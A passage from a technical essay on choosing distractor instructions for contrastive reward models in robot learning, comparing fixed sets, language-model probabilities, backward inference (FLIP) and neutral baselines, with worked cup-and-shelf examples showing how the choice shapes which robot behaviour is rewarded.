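If the writer also sees the first observation, it can avoid absent objects, and the set still stays the same for every attempt that starts from that scene. The first observation also restores a version of the information bound. Suppose the writer does not see the target and draws alternatives independently from the requests that people would make in this scene. Then, with $o_1$ for the first observation,

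$$\log N + \mathbb{E}[\log q] \;\le\; I(\ell^*; \tau \mid o_1)$$

The right-hand side of the bound excludes whatever the scene alone reveals about the instruction, so a scorer gains nothing by detecting a cup on the table. Glossop and colleagues use a similar quantity, the mutual information between instruction and action given the current observation, to explain why their alternatives help. But no language model reproduces the distribution of human requests exactly, and to write near-misses on purpose, a model must be given the target, which violates the independence that the bound requires.

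The third option is to show the language model the whole trajectory, as *RoboReward* does. This works well for training data, because the model can avoid instructions that the video satisfies and grade the rest. But when the distractors are for scoring new attempts, this makes them depend on the behaviour being scored.

In the cup example, suppose the language model sees each trajectory and must write one similar instruction that the trajectory does not satisfy. For trajectory A, with the red cup, it writes "put the blue cup on the shelf". For trajectory B, which satisfies that instruction, it writes "put the blue cup in the drawer" instead.

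| | A: red cup on the shelf | B: blue cup on the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the target | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Score of "put the blue cup on the shelf" | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Score of "put the blue cup in the drawer" | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| $q$ with both distractors for both attempts | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| $q$ with a distractor written for each attempt | **0.62** | **0.73** |

The attempt with the right cup earns more than the one with the wrong cup when both share a set of distractors, but less when each has its own set. This happens because the rule against instructions that the attempt satisfies removed the one distractor that would have exposed the mistake. Separate sets can also give identical attempts different rewards. If the writer happened to choose the drawer instruction for a second copy of A, that copy would earn 0.88 instead of 0.62.

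Grades don't carry over between attempts either. "Place pepper in the shelf" may deserve a 3 if the robot put the pepper in the pot, but it deserves a 1 if the robot never moved. Distractors written at decision points have a milder form of this problem, since two attempts that diverged earlier will reach different decision points.

A designer can avoid all this by writing the set before scoring begins, checking it against a successful demonstration and using it for every attempt. The language model can still use trajectories from an earlier stage. In the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, the policy opened the wrong drawer and failed the task in 14.1% of attempts before any training on a learned reward. A language model shown 20 of those attempts would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure, and could add "open the top drawer" to the fixed set. That distractor helps only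 if the scorer can tell the drawers apart, which Robometer could barely do.

### Do the writer and the scorer share blind spots?

Kondoh and colleagues object that generated instructions require costly relabelling by large models and inherit those models' limits in spatial and physical reasoning. Liang and colleagues add in their survey that a scorer can share shortcuts with the model that labelled its data. If the labelling model can't tell whether a cup is on the shelf or just in front of it, the scorer may learn the same confusion.

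Results in *RoboReward* give some reason for concern that GPT-5 mini did well partly by agreeing with its own labels. It planned and checked the instructions, and it was also one of the 22 models in the final test. On the subsets that the procedure produced, its error was 0.683, compared with 0.894 for the untrained 8B version of Qwen3-VL. On RoboArena, where the grades originally came from people, its error was 0.862, slightly worse than Qwen3-VL's 0.847. The subsets differ in other ways too, which could also explain why GPT-5 mini's lead disappeared.

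A person checked every test item, but saw the proposed grade and GPT-5 mini's reasons for accepting it, which may have swayed their judgment in borderline cases.

Training on the instructions also did not make the scorer reject the wrong drawer. When Luo and colleagues trained a policy on rewards from RoboReward-8B, its success rate rose by 5.9 percentage points, but the rate at which it failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 11.6 points. When the reward was the simulator's record of success, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer failure rate by 1.6.

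The prompts may be part of the cause. They require instructions with grades 3 and 4 to keep the original object, so a near-miss that names a different drawer can't receive either grade. The checking prompt's rubric lists handling the wrong object as an example of grade 1, but a separate rule in that prompt rejects any instruction whose main object doesn't match the one in the video. If applied literally, that rule would discard "put the blue cup on the shelf" for a video of the red cup. It is unclear how often this happened.

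The best reply to the objection is that writing a distractor takes less perception than judging one. A text-only model can write "open the top drawer" even though it cannot watch a video to see which drawer opened. Shared blind spots therefore matter most for grading and checking, where a designer can use a different model, real demonstrations or people.

The reply is weaker if the model writing the distractors relies on its own description of a new attempt. *RoboReward* examines a failure in which Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the top grade to an attempt that left a drawer closed. When asked to describe the video, the model wrote that the gripper had grasped the handle and pulled. A model with this fault would write distractors for events that never happened. The risk is lower with successful demonstrations, because the prompt can state that the robot completed the task.

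### Variety and cost

A language model may also repeat the same few alternatives. Momeni and colleagues saw a version of this in the uneven use of phrases about hair. Prompts narrow the range further. A designer can counter this by showing the model its earlier answers and by asking for one alternative per requirement, which combines written distractors with minimal edits. The distractors still need a text-only check, since fluent sentences can have a recognisable style.

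Some failures are hard to express as a different instruction. A robot that spills half the water on its way to the plant has still followed "water the plant", but badly. According to Liang and colleagues, counterfactual instructions train a scorer to recognize which task the robot performed, while real failures provide examples of the subtle quality and safety errors that synthetic examples tend to miss. They also found that RoboReward is good at identifying completed attempts but poor at detecting setbacks along the way. Advocates can accept this and still use written instructions for errors that words can describe and real failures for the rest.

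The number of model calls depends on how often the language model writes new distractors. The procedure in *RoboReward* needs at least seven calls per video: one to describe it, one to plan, four to write and one to check. A training run by Luo and colleagues had 5,040 attempts at one task, so writing new distractors for each attempt would take over 35,000 calls. Writing a fixed set for that task would take seven calls, plus any retries, and would also keep the rewards comparable across attempts.

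## The case for scoring without a chosen set

In the cup example, the correct trajectory has so far received rewards of 0.94, 0.64, 0.62 and 0.46 with different distractors, although the robot's behaviour and the target instruction stayed the same. One conclusion is that any hand-picked set of distractors is arbitrary, so the reward should not depend on one.

A designer who accepts this argument can replace the chosen set with all the instructions a language model might have written, the instruction the model predicts, a similarity measure that uses distractors only in training, or a single neutral description. Each has worked to some extent, but the designer usually still has to choose alternatives in some other form.

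### Every possible instruction at once

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so the probabilities of all complete texts also add up to 1. The model's probability for the target instruction given the trajectory, $p(\ell^* \mid \tau)$, is therefore already a share of a fixed total. *TOPReward* bases its reward for robots on this probability.

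Bayes' rule shows which alternatives the target competes with:

$$\log p(\ell^* \mid \tau) = \log p(\ell^*) + \log p(\tau \mid \ell^*) - \log \sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\, p(\tau \mid \ell)$$

Here $p(\tau \mid \ell)$ is the probability that an agent following $\ell$ would produce the trajectory, and $p(\ell)$ is the instruction's prior probability. The last term serves the same role as the denominator of $q$, but it covers every instruction and weights each one by $p(\ell)$. The model does not need to compute this sum explicitly, so scoring takes one pass instead of one per distractor.

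Some early evidence for using this probability comes from the pragmatic listener of Fried and colleagues. An ordinary instruction-following model proposed 40 action sequences, and a speaker model helped re-rank them by how probable each one made the instruction. On directions through simulated hallways, accuracy rose by 3 to 5 percentage points for single sentences and by 9 to 11 points for whole routes. On three tasks about rearranging objects, the gains were 2.3, 1.8 and 0 points. Adding ten speaker models helped more than adding ten more instruction-following models, so the improvement didn't come only from combining more models.

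The final ranking also used the instruction-following model's probabilities, with a weight tuned on separate data, partly because a speaker model may be poorly calibrated on inputs unlike its training data. This is a bigger problem when the speaker model's score is used as a reward. Re-ranking 40 plausible routes keeps the inputs close to the training data, but reinforcement learning searches for any behaviour that scores well, even if it is unlike that data.

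### Common sentences and rare ones

The term $\log p(\ell^*)$ in the formula does not depend on what the agent did. Suppose a model assigns the following log-probabilities to three instructions before and after it receives a trajectory in which a robot puts the red cup on the shelf.

| Instruction | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "put the red cup on the shelf" | −14 | −4 | 10 |
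| "stand the crimson mug on the ledge" | −32 | −22 | 10 |
| "close the drawer" | −9 | −15 | −6 |

Even given the video, the model assigns a far higher probability to the false instruction about the drawer than to the true but unusual one about the crimson mug. Subtracting $\log p(\ell)$ from each instruction's log-probability given the video corrects this. The difference, known as pointwise mutual information, measures how much the trajectory raised or lowered the probability of the instruction.

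For any one instruction, the correction is a constant, so it can't change which of two attempts earns more. Fried and colleagues could leave it out because they compared action sequences for a fixed instruction. The correction is needed when several instructions share a threshold, or when one policy learns many tasks from rewards that should be on the same scale. With a threshold of −10 on the raw log-probability, even the successful attempt above would fail under the crimson-mug wording.

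*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) studies this correction in multiple-choice questions. One question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A language model assigns more probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option but leaves less probability for "whirlpool bath". This is surface form competition, in which different wordings of the same answer share a limited amount of probability. Raw probability therefore favours answers with few paraphrases.

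The same thing happens when the alternatives are all possible instructions. "Put the red cup on the shelf" competes with "place the red cup on the shelf" and many other versions, so even a perfect trajectory leaves $p(\ell^* \mid \tau)$ well below 1. In a simple case, the correction removes this effect completely. Let $m$ be the meaning of the target, and suppose that the trajectory affects the wording only through the meaning. Then $p(\ell^* \mid \tau) = p(m \mid \tau)\, p(\ell^* \mid m)$, and

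$$\log \frac{p(\ell^* \mid \tau)}{p(\ell^*)} = \log \frac{p(m \mid \tau)}{p(m)}$$

The part due to this particular wording cancels, but the trajectory can also affect the wording directly. If the video shows the cup's handle, the model may assign a higher probability to "mug", which lowers the probability of the target even though the robot did the task correctly. The correction can't fix this, because $p(\ell^*)$ is the same for every video.

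It is also unclear how to measure $p(\ell)$. Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates of an answer's probability without any context varied wildly, so they measured it after a short phrase typical of the task, such as "because" for questions about causes. For a robot, the context could be the words "the instruction was" or the first camera frame, and each would give a different reward scale.

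The correction doesn't always help. With the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy on one set of science questions from 33.2% to 58.0% but lowered it on another from 73.5% to 63.3%. Newer models may give better estimates than GPT-3, but any model that spreads its probability over strings will have some surface form competition.

### What the model expects people to ask for

The correction removes $\log p(\ell^*)$ but leaves the weights $p(\ell)$ inside the sum. These weights affect how much the robot loses by taking the wrong cup.

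We can see this in the cup example by treating the scores as values of $\log p(\tau \mid \ell)$ and considering only instructions about putting the red or the blue cup on the shelf. Red-cup instructions, including the target, score 4.0 on trajectory A (red cup) and 3.5 on trajectory B (blue cup), while blue-cup instructions score 3.5 on A and 4.0 on B.

| What the model expects people to ask for | Lead of A over B in $\log p(\ell^* \mid \tau)$ |
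|---|---|
| Almost always the red cup | 0.00 |
| The red cup twice as often as the blue | 0.34 |
| Both equally often | 0.50 |
| The blue cup twice as often as the red | 0.66 |
| Almost always the blue cup | 1.00 |

If the model assigns a very high probability to the request for the red cup before seeing the trajectory, the robot's actions hardly affect the score, and taking the wrong cup barely lowers it. The weights on the alternative instructions still depend on the model's training text, even though nobody chose those instructions by hand.

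Wrong assumptions about what people might have said can also do harm. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) asked people to advise tourists who were picking mushrooms. A mushroom's value depended on its colour and texture. Participants could give an instruction, such as "take the spotted green mushroom", or describe the value of one feature. A literal listener took the message at face value, while a pragmatic listener considered why the speaker had chosen it from a menu of 9 instructions and 16 descriptions.

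The pragmatic listener earned an average reward of 0.94 per choice across all the mushroom patches a tourist might visit, compared with 0.79 for the literal listener. The whole gain came from the 1,203 instructions, where pragmatic inference raised the reward by 0.423. It lowered the reward by 0.067 on the 1,569 descriptions.

The gain partly reflects a weak baseline. If a patch didn't contain the mushroom named in the instruction, the literal listener picked at random, so almost any sensible inference would have helped. The loss on descriptions matters more here. The speaker model assumed that people would exaggerate if this led to better choices, for example by saying a feature was worth +2 when it was worth +1. Participants usually told the truth, so for descriptions, reasoning about alternatives was slightly worse than believing what people said.

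A designer can also sum over possible goals instead of possible sentences. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that watches a person act and hears a request such as "Can you pass me the red key?" For each possible goal, the assistant works out a plan, summarises part of it as a command and uses a language model to estimate how likely the person's words are given that command. In a puzzle about reaching one of four gems, it gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 when it used only the words and 0.31 when it used only the actions. Human observers averaged 0.67.

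A list of goals includes each goal once, however many ways there are to ask for it, but someone still has to write the list. Tan and colleagues treated all the goals on their list as equally likely, and they note that going through every possibility becomes impractical as the numbers of goals, plans and commands grow.

### Guessing the instruction from the result

A model can also guess the instruction from the result, and the reward is higher the closer the guess is to the real instruction. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) tested this method, which they call FLIP, on text responses in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*. The method needs no distractors, and because the language model doesn't see the instruction, it can't simply agree that the response followed it.

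FLIP uses the F1 score to compare the guessed instruction with the original. Precision is the share of words in the guess that also appear in the original, recall is the share of words in the original that also appear in the guess, and F1 is their harmonic mean. Capitalization, punctuation and articles don't affect the score.

Wang and colleagues tested 13 language models with at most 8 billion parameters on 1,313 prompts. The task was to pick the best of four responses to each prompt, so chance accuracy is 25%. For comparison, they also asked the same models to judge the responses directly, by rating each one, comparing pairs or ranking all four. The table shows average accuracy in percent, with the best of these judging methods in the last column.

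| What the responses differed in | FLIP | Best judging method |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 59.6 | 27.3 |
| Factual accuracy | 27.9 | 20.0 |
| Mathematics | 27.2 | 21.2 |
| Following precise constraints | 23.3 | 18.0 |
| All four | 34.5 | 21.0 |

The judging methods did worse than chance overall partly because ties and badly formatted answers counted as wrong, so part of FLIP's advantage comes from cases where a small model produced no usable verdict. With models of 12 to 32 billion parameters, the best judging method beat FLIP on factual accuracy (32.9% against 27.9%) and mathematics (36.1% against 26.3%), but FLIP led by a wide margin on staying on topic.

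The low score on precise constraints is the most important result for choosing distractors. An off-topic response is like a robot watering a plant when asked to move a cup, an error that even random distractors can expose. A response that breaks a precise constraint is more like a robot taking the wrong cup. A constraint may also be hard to infer from the response. Someone who reads a 100-word answer, for example, is unlikely to guess that the instruction asked for exactly 100 words.

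FLIP rewards helped in training. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 62.3 on five benchmarks before training, 64.6 after training on FLIP rewards from a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and 63.5 after training on the same smaller model's ratings. The 1.1-point gain over ratings is modest and might not hold up over repeated runs.

FLIP has no set of distractors, but it needs a measure of similarity. The table shows F1 scores for possible guesses when the real instruction is "put the red cup on the shelf".

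| What the robot did | Guessed instruction | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Moved the red cup | "put the red cup on the shelf" | 1.00 |
| Moved the blue cup | "put the blue cup on the shelf" | 0.80 |
| Moved the red cup and closed the drawer | "put the red cup on the shelf and close the drawer" | 0.77 |
| Moved the red cup | "stand the crimson mug on the ledge" | 0.20 |

A guess that identifies the wrong cup scores four times as high as an unusual guess that identifies the right one. F1 also ignores word order, so "put the cup on the plate" and "put the plate on the cup" match perfectly.

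In tests by Wang and colleagues, F1 gave higher accuracy than two measures that compare meanings. With four models from the Qwen3 family, accuracy was 37.4% with F1, 27.7% with the similarity of text embeddings, and 21.0% when the model itself rated how similar the instructions were. Wang and colleagues suggest that embeddings place related but different things, such as New York City and Los Angeles, too close together. An embedding that does the same to "red cup" and "blue cup" would repeat the problem that distractors were meant to solve. The comparison used the same benchmark as the main results, so F1's lead may be smaller elsewhere.

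FLIP also assumes that the result clearly matches one instruction. Wang and colleagues found no case in their data where different instructions could have produced the same response, but they had left out a group of questions with one-word answers, and FLIP did best on long responses. They hope to extend the method to video and robotics, where this assumption is harder to meet. A short video of an arm moving a cup may fit "put the red cup on the shelf", "tidy the table" and "pick up the cup". Because FLIP makes only one guess, a small change in the video could switch the guess from one of these to another and change the reward a lot.

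### Decoys in training but not in the reward

DISCERN, the image-goal system of Warde-Farley and colleagues, draws its goals and decoys at random from a store of the agent's past observations, which changes as the agent explores. The decoys help train the scorer, but the reward is only the similarity between the final state and the goal.

A made-up example shows why they considered this less noisy. DISCERN multiplies similarities by $K + 1$ before the softmax, so with nine decoys the factor is 10. Suppose the final state has a similarity of 0.90 to the goal. If all nine decoys have a similarity of 0, $q$ is above 0.99. If one decoy's similarity rises to 0.95, $q$ falls to 0.38. The DISCERN reward is 0.90 in both cases.

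The drawback of this stability is that the agent earns 0.90 even though it has moved closer to a different goal. A lucky draw of decoys would have revealed the mistake. Without decoys in the reward, catching it depends on whether the scorer has already learned to distinguish the two goals.

The scorer learns this only if its training contains suitable decoys. If no two images in the store differ in the colour of a cup, the decoy comparison won't train the scorer to represent colour. This can be an advantage for DISCERN, which was meant to measure similarity only in what the agent can control. For instructions, it means that choosing the training data also chooses the distractors. Luo and colleagues likewise thought different training examples would fix Robometer's confusion between drawers.

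### One neutral description

The smallest possible comparison uses a single description that omits the task. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* pairs the target "a humanoid robot kneeling" with the baseline "a humanoid robot". The difference between the two text vectors should represent kneeling and exclude the features that every image of the robot shares.

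Let $\mathbf{g}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ be the CLIP vectors for the target, the baseline and the current image, each scaled to length 1. Draw a line through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$ and find the point on it closest to $\mathbf{s}$. Let $t$ be the position of this point, with 0 at the baseline and 1 at the target, and let $\mathbf{s}_\perp$ be the part of $\mathbf{s}$ that lies off the line. The paper's reward then simplifies to

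$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - t)^2 \lVert \mathbf{g} - \mathbf{b} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \alpha)^2 \lVert \mathbf{s}_\perp \rVert^2$$

The designer sets $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At 0, $R$ is the ordinary cosine similarity between image and target. At 1, anything off the line has no effect, and the image affects the reward only through $t$, which rises with $\mathbf{s} \cdot \mathbf{g} - \mathbf{s} \cdot \mathbf{b}$, the margin of the target over one distractor. The neutral description is therefore a distractor set with one member, which is unusual because it is true of every trajectory, including successful ones.

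Like $q$, the margin over this baseline cancels anything that raises both similarities equally, such as a sharper picture. Subtracting $\log p(\ell^*)$ can't do this, because that term is the same for every image.

In one test, a simulated car had to climb a hill. Once the researchers made the scenery more realistic, the baseline gave the reward a shape much like the hill's slope, and agents succeeded every time for most values of $\alpha$. The baseline made little difference when agents had to balance a pole on a cart. Humanoid robots learned five of eight poses, including kneeling and the splits, but never learned to stand on one leg or cross their arms. Those success rates alone don't show what the baseline contributed.

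Intermediate values of $\alpha$ mostly worked better than 0 or 1. The researchers avoided relying on $\alpha = 1$ because the direction from baseline to target may miss something relevant. For instance, the direction from "a robot beside a table" to "a red cup on the shelf" includes the cup, the shelf and the colour, so a blue cup on the shelf would probably go most of the way along it.

A designer also has to decide how much the neutral description should mention. Suppose "a robot beside a table" scores 2.0 on both cup trajectories. The margins are 2.0 for the red cup and 1.5 for the blue one, so the wrong cup gets 75% of the reward for the right one. If the baseline is instead "a cup on the shelf" and scores 3.8 on both, the margins are 0.2 and −0.3. The gap between the trajectories is 0.5 either way, but if negative rewards are set to zero, the wrong cup still gets 1.5 under the first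 baseline and nothing under the second. The second baseline is more useful but less neutral, since whoever wrote it knew that the colour would matter.

### Is a hidden choice better than a visible one?

None of these methods removes the choice entirely, but making it before anyone knows the target has advantages. The probabilities a language model assigns to instructions are the same for every policy under test, so a designer can't adjust them, even by accident, to make one policy look good. They also cover far more alternatives than anyone could write down. For a general-purpose reward across thousands of tasks, these advantages may matter more than precise control over any one task.

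The objection that hand-picked sets are arbitrary is weaker when the designer knows which mistakes to expect. The designer can add "open the top drawer" to a set in a minute, while changing how much weight a language model gives that sentence may require more training.

A designer who prefers the language model's probability can still inspect the alternatives it implies, by sampling 100 instructions from the model for a video of a known mistake, such as the robot putting the blue cup on the shelf. A kind of instruction that holds 5% of the probability has a 99.4% chance of appearing at least once. If all 100 say "the cup" without giving a colour, the model probably isn't using the colour, and its probability for "put the red cup on the shelf" will be a poor guide to whether the robot took the right cup.

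## How the distractor set changes which behaviour is rewarded

An alternative instruction helps tell two trajectories apart only if its own score differs between them, whether a person writes it or a language model implies it. In the cup example, the three unrelated distractors each score the same on both trajectories, but "put the blue cup on the shelf" scores 3.5 on trajectory A (red cup) and 4.0 on trajectory B (blue cup). The table shows the effect of adding it to the set and changing nothing else.

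| Distractors | $q$ for A | $q$ for B | Failure rate above which the wrong cup pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Close the drawer", "wipe the table", "water the plant" | 0.937 | 0.901 | 5% |
| The same three, plus "put the blue cup on the shelf" | 0.598 | 0.362 | 59% |

The last column again assumes that the robot sometimes fails when it goes for the red cup but never when it goes for the blue one, and that a failed attempt scores 0 under every instruction. With the extra distractor, the robot would have to fail in well over half of its attempts at the red cup before going for the blue cup earned a higher average reward.

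### Training pushes away from the closest distractor

The quantity $\log q$ is the target's score minus the logarithm of a sum over all $N$ instructions. A small change to the trajectory, such as moving the gripper a centimetre, changes the second part by the average change in score over all $N$ instructions, weighted by each instruction's share of the probability. The target's own share is $q$. Collecting the two terms that contain the target gives

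$$\nabla \log q = (1 - q)\left[\nabla s(\tau, \ell^*) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \nabla s(\tau, d_k)\right], \qquad w_k = \frac{\exp s(\tau, d_k)}{\sum_{j} \exp s(\tau, d_j)}$$

The gradient $\nabla$ is the direction of change in the trajectory that raises a quantity fastest. Most reinforcement learning algorithms never compute the scorer's gradient. Instead, they make many attempts and reinforce the ones that score better. When attempts differ only slightly, though, the gradient still shows which differences raise the score.

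The factor $1 - q$ sets the strength of the push. The addition makes the push more than six times as strong on both trajectories, raising the factor from 0.063 to 0.402 on A and from 0.099 to 0.638 on B. If the reward is $q$ instead of $\log q$, the expression is also multiplied by $q$, so the push also fades when the target is far behind the distractors.

The weights $w_k$ set its direction. On trajectory A with the unrelated set, "wipe the table" has a weight of 45% and the other two have 27% each, so training favours behaviour that looks less like wiping tables, but a robot holding a cup already looks unlike one wiping a table. Adding "put the blue cup on the shelf" to the set gives that instruction 90% of the weight on A and 94% on B.

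The weights also shift as the agent learns. Before the robot has moved, all the instructions may score about the same, in which case each distractor has a quarter of the weight. Once the robot has picked up a cup, nearly all of the weight moves to the distractor that names the other cup. A mixed set therefore works as a rough curriculum without any schedule, provided the scorer can tell the close instructions apart.

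### Quality, safety and side effects can cancel

Split the scorer's output into a part $g$ that is the same under every instruction and a part $h$ that depends on the instruction:

$$s(\tau, \ell) = g(\tau) + h(\tau, \ell)$$

The factor $e^{g(\tau)}$ then cancels in $q$, so a video does not score higher for being well lit. This is a drawback when $g$ reflects how smoothly the arm moved or what it broke, because those differences do not affect $q$ either.

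Suppose that in trajectory C the robot puts the red cup on the shelf and knocks over a glass. The scorer deducts 1.0 for the accident under every instruction.

| | A: red cup on the shelf | C: the same, with a glass knocked over |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the target | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Score of "put the blue cup on the shelf" | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Scores of the unrelated distractors | 0, 0.5, 0 | −1, −0.5, −1 |
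| $q$ | 0.598 | 0.598 |

Knocking the glass over lowers the target's bare score by a full point but does not lower $q$. If steering round the glass makes the robot drop the cup even slightly more often, training on $q$ favours knocking the glass over.

The cancellation is only partial if the unrelated instructions are already at the bottom of the scorer's range. Suppose they stay at 0, 0.5 and 0 on trajectory C. If those three are the only distractors, the accident lowers the log-odds of $q$ by the full 1.0. Adding the blue-cup instruction reduces the drop to 0.16, because that instruction loses a point along with the target. A similar distractor therefore makes the reward more sensitive to the difference between the two instructions but less sensitive to what they share. Mined instructions, minimal edits and written near-misses all have this drawback.

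One remedy is to name the accident in a distractor. "Put the red cup on the shelf and knock over the glass" might score 3.0 on A and 3.5 on C. Adding it to the set in the table gives 0.49 for A and 0.30 for C. But a designer can't list everything a robot could break. People also don't ask robots to knock over glasses, so the wording may reveal that the instruction is a distractor.

A simpler remedy is to reward quality with a separate term outside $q$. For example, adding a tenth of the bare score to $\log q$ gives −0.11 for A, −0.21 for C and −0.67 for the wrong cup, which is a sensible order. However, this also makes the reward depend slightly on lighting again. If the robot has a sensor for collisions, penalising them separately avoids this problem.

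### Exaggeration

Under the gradient formula, any change that lowers a distractor's score still raises the reward, even after the robot has done what the instruction says.

A robot hand starts at the front edge of a table, with a red cup 40 cm ahead and 10 cm to the right. The instruction is "pick up the red cup" and the only distractor is "pick up the blue cup". When the hand is 20 cm in from the edge, a scorer estimates which cup it is heading for. For each cup, the scorer adds the length of the path so far to the straight-line distance from the hand to that cup, then deducts 1 for every 10 cm by which the total exceeds the direct route from the start.

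| Path to the red cup | $q$ halfway, blue cup 20 cm to the left of the red one | $q$ halfway, blue cup 20 cm to the right of the red one |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Swings 10 cm to the right | **0.76** | 0.39 |
| Swings 10 cm to the left | 0.39 | **0.66** |

In each case, the best of the three paths bends away from the blue cup. The bend makes the trip about 4 cm longer and does not make the robot more likely to reach the red cup. Moving the blue cup reverses the direction of the best path's bend, although the target and the scorer stay the same.

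Roboticists call movement legible when an observer can guess its goal early. People who work next to a robot may want legible movement, since a hand that swings wide shows which cup it is reaching for. For someone who only wants the cup, the wide swing is wasted motion caused by the reward.

The robot can still exaggerate the final state when only that state is scored, although it no longer has a reason to swing. Suppose it shelves the red cup and then hides the blue one in a drawer, which lowers the score of "put the blue cup on the shelf" from 3.5 to 2.5 and raises $q$ from 0.60 to 0.78. Without a distractor about the blue cup, the robot would have no reason to touch it. A yes-or-no reward limits this because the robot earns nothing more by going further once it has passed the threshold.

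### Alternatives the person never considered

As in the rational speech acts model, the comparison treats every distractor as something the person could have said but chose not to. The inference fails if the distractor never occurred to them.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person chose from. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. The shopper notices only the expensive one with flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

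The same mistake can arise with instructions. Suppose a person sees only a blue cup, because a box hides the red one, and says "put the cup on the shelf". The robot sees both cups. The target scores 4.0 whichever cup the robot takes, so the bare score doesn't favour either. Suppose the only distractor is "put the blue cup on the shelf", which scores the usual 3.5 if the robot takes the red cup and 4.0 if it takes the blue one. Then $q$ is 0.62 for the red cup and 0.50 for the blue one. The robot learns to take the red cup, which the person didn't know about, because this scoring assumes that someone who wanted the blue cup would have said so.

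Freedman and colleagues simulated a robot that was wrong about which routes a person could choose from. The robot watched the person's route through a grid with patches of lava, inferred what the person cared about, and acted on the inference. The table gives the mean regret, which is the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the true set of routes.

| Could the person choose the best option? | The robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
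|---|---|---|
| Yes | Contains only some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Contains all of them and more | −0.04 |
| Yes | Lacks some and adds others | −0.001 |
| No | Contains all of them and more | 0.23 |
| No | Lacks some and adds others | 2.06 |

The first two figures mirror each other, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. If the person would make the same choice from either set, swapping the sets turns a loss into an equal gain, so the error does no harm on average. A few large losses account for the last figure, since the median regret was zero in every row and the largest loss was 24.7. These losses occur when the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's set, which leads the robot to infer that the person wants the opposite of what they actually want.

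They suggest assuming a set that is too large rather than too small, because a large set is less likely to leave the person's choice at the bottom. This is only a hint for choosing distractors, since routes on small grids are very different from household instructions. But it points to a weakness of sets that contain only near neighbours. With the blue-cup instruction as the only distractor, a robot that does nothing gets 0.50, the same as for shelving the red cup the person wanted. Adding the three unrelated instructions lowers the reward for doing nothing to 0.20 and leaves the blue cup at 0.48. Shelving the red cup still earns the highest reward, but shelving the blue one is now clearly better than doing nothing.

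### Instructions that almost any behaviour satisfies

A large set may also contain instructions like "move the arm", which nearly every trajectory satisfies. Suppose this instruction scores 5.0 whatever the robot does. If we add it to the three unrelated distractors and the blue-cup instruction, it gets 80% of the weight on trajectory A. Because its score is fixed, most of the push away from distractors disappears, and A's log-odds lead over B falls from 0.96 to 0.61.

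Research on inferring goals from behaviour has a correction for this. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, built an agent that practises reaching goals of its own choosing and later imitates a single demonstration by working out its goal. If the demonstrator earns $r_g(s_t, a_t)$ towards goal $g$ at each step, the probability of the goal given the demonstration is

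$$p(g \mid \tau) \propto p(g) \exp\left(\sum_t r_g(s_t, a_t) - \log Z_g\right)$$

The normaliser $Z_g$ measures how much reward for $g$ trajectories would collect in general. Everyone who leaves a building passes through the front door, so a demonstration that reaches the door is weak evidence that the door was the goal. Subtracting $\log Z_g$ corrects for this. Wantlin and colleagues prove that forward-backward representations, an established method that omits the normaliser, can systematically misidentify what the demonstrator was doing.

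For a finite set of instructions, a designer can estimate each instruction's normaliser by averaging $\exp s(\tau, \ell)$ over a store of varied trajectories, then subtract its logarithm from the instruction's score. The score for "Move the arm" drops from 5.0 to 0 on every trajectory, so it stops dominating the set. Because the correction changes the distractors' relative weights, it can change which behaviour scores best.

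The estimate depends on the stored trajectories. If most of them show a robot putting cups on shelves, the correction will heavily discount instructions about cups on shelves, which may include the most useful distractors. Wantlin and colleagues faced a harder version of the problem, in which any state could be a goal, and found the normaliser difficult to estimate. They trained a model to infer the goal directly from the trajectory.

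### A correct ranking may not be enough

When the distractor set includes "put the blue cup on the shelf", taking the right cup earns clearly more reward than taking the wrong one. Training can still make the robot take the wrong cup more often.

Luo and colleagues show how this happens, using a standard formula for training that penalises a policy for straying from its starting point. With initial policy $\pi_0$, reward $r$ and penalty strength $\beta$, the best policy is

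$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

An outcome therefore becomes more common at first if its average reward exceeds the average over the attempts it competes with. On the drawer task, the initial policy's attempts averaged a reward of 0.32 under Robometer, because most of them achieved little. Successes averaged 0.64 and attempts that opened the wrong drawer averaged 0.61. Both are far above 0.32, so both became more common, even though opening the wrong drawer scored slightly lower than opening the right one.

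The same rule applies to a contrastive reward. Suppose the untrained robot shelves the red cup in 20% of attempts, the blue cup in 20% and neither in 60%.

| Reward | Red cup | Blue cup | Nothing | Average | Blue cup at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q$, three unrelated distractors | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.52 | more common |
| $q$, the same three plus the blue-cup instruction | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.31 | more common |
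| $q$, the blue-cup instruction alone | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.50 | less common |
| Margin over the best of all four distractors | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | less common |

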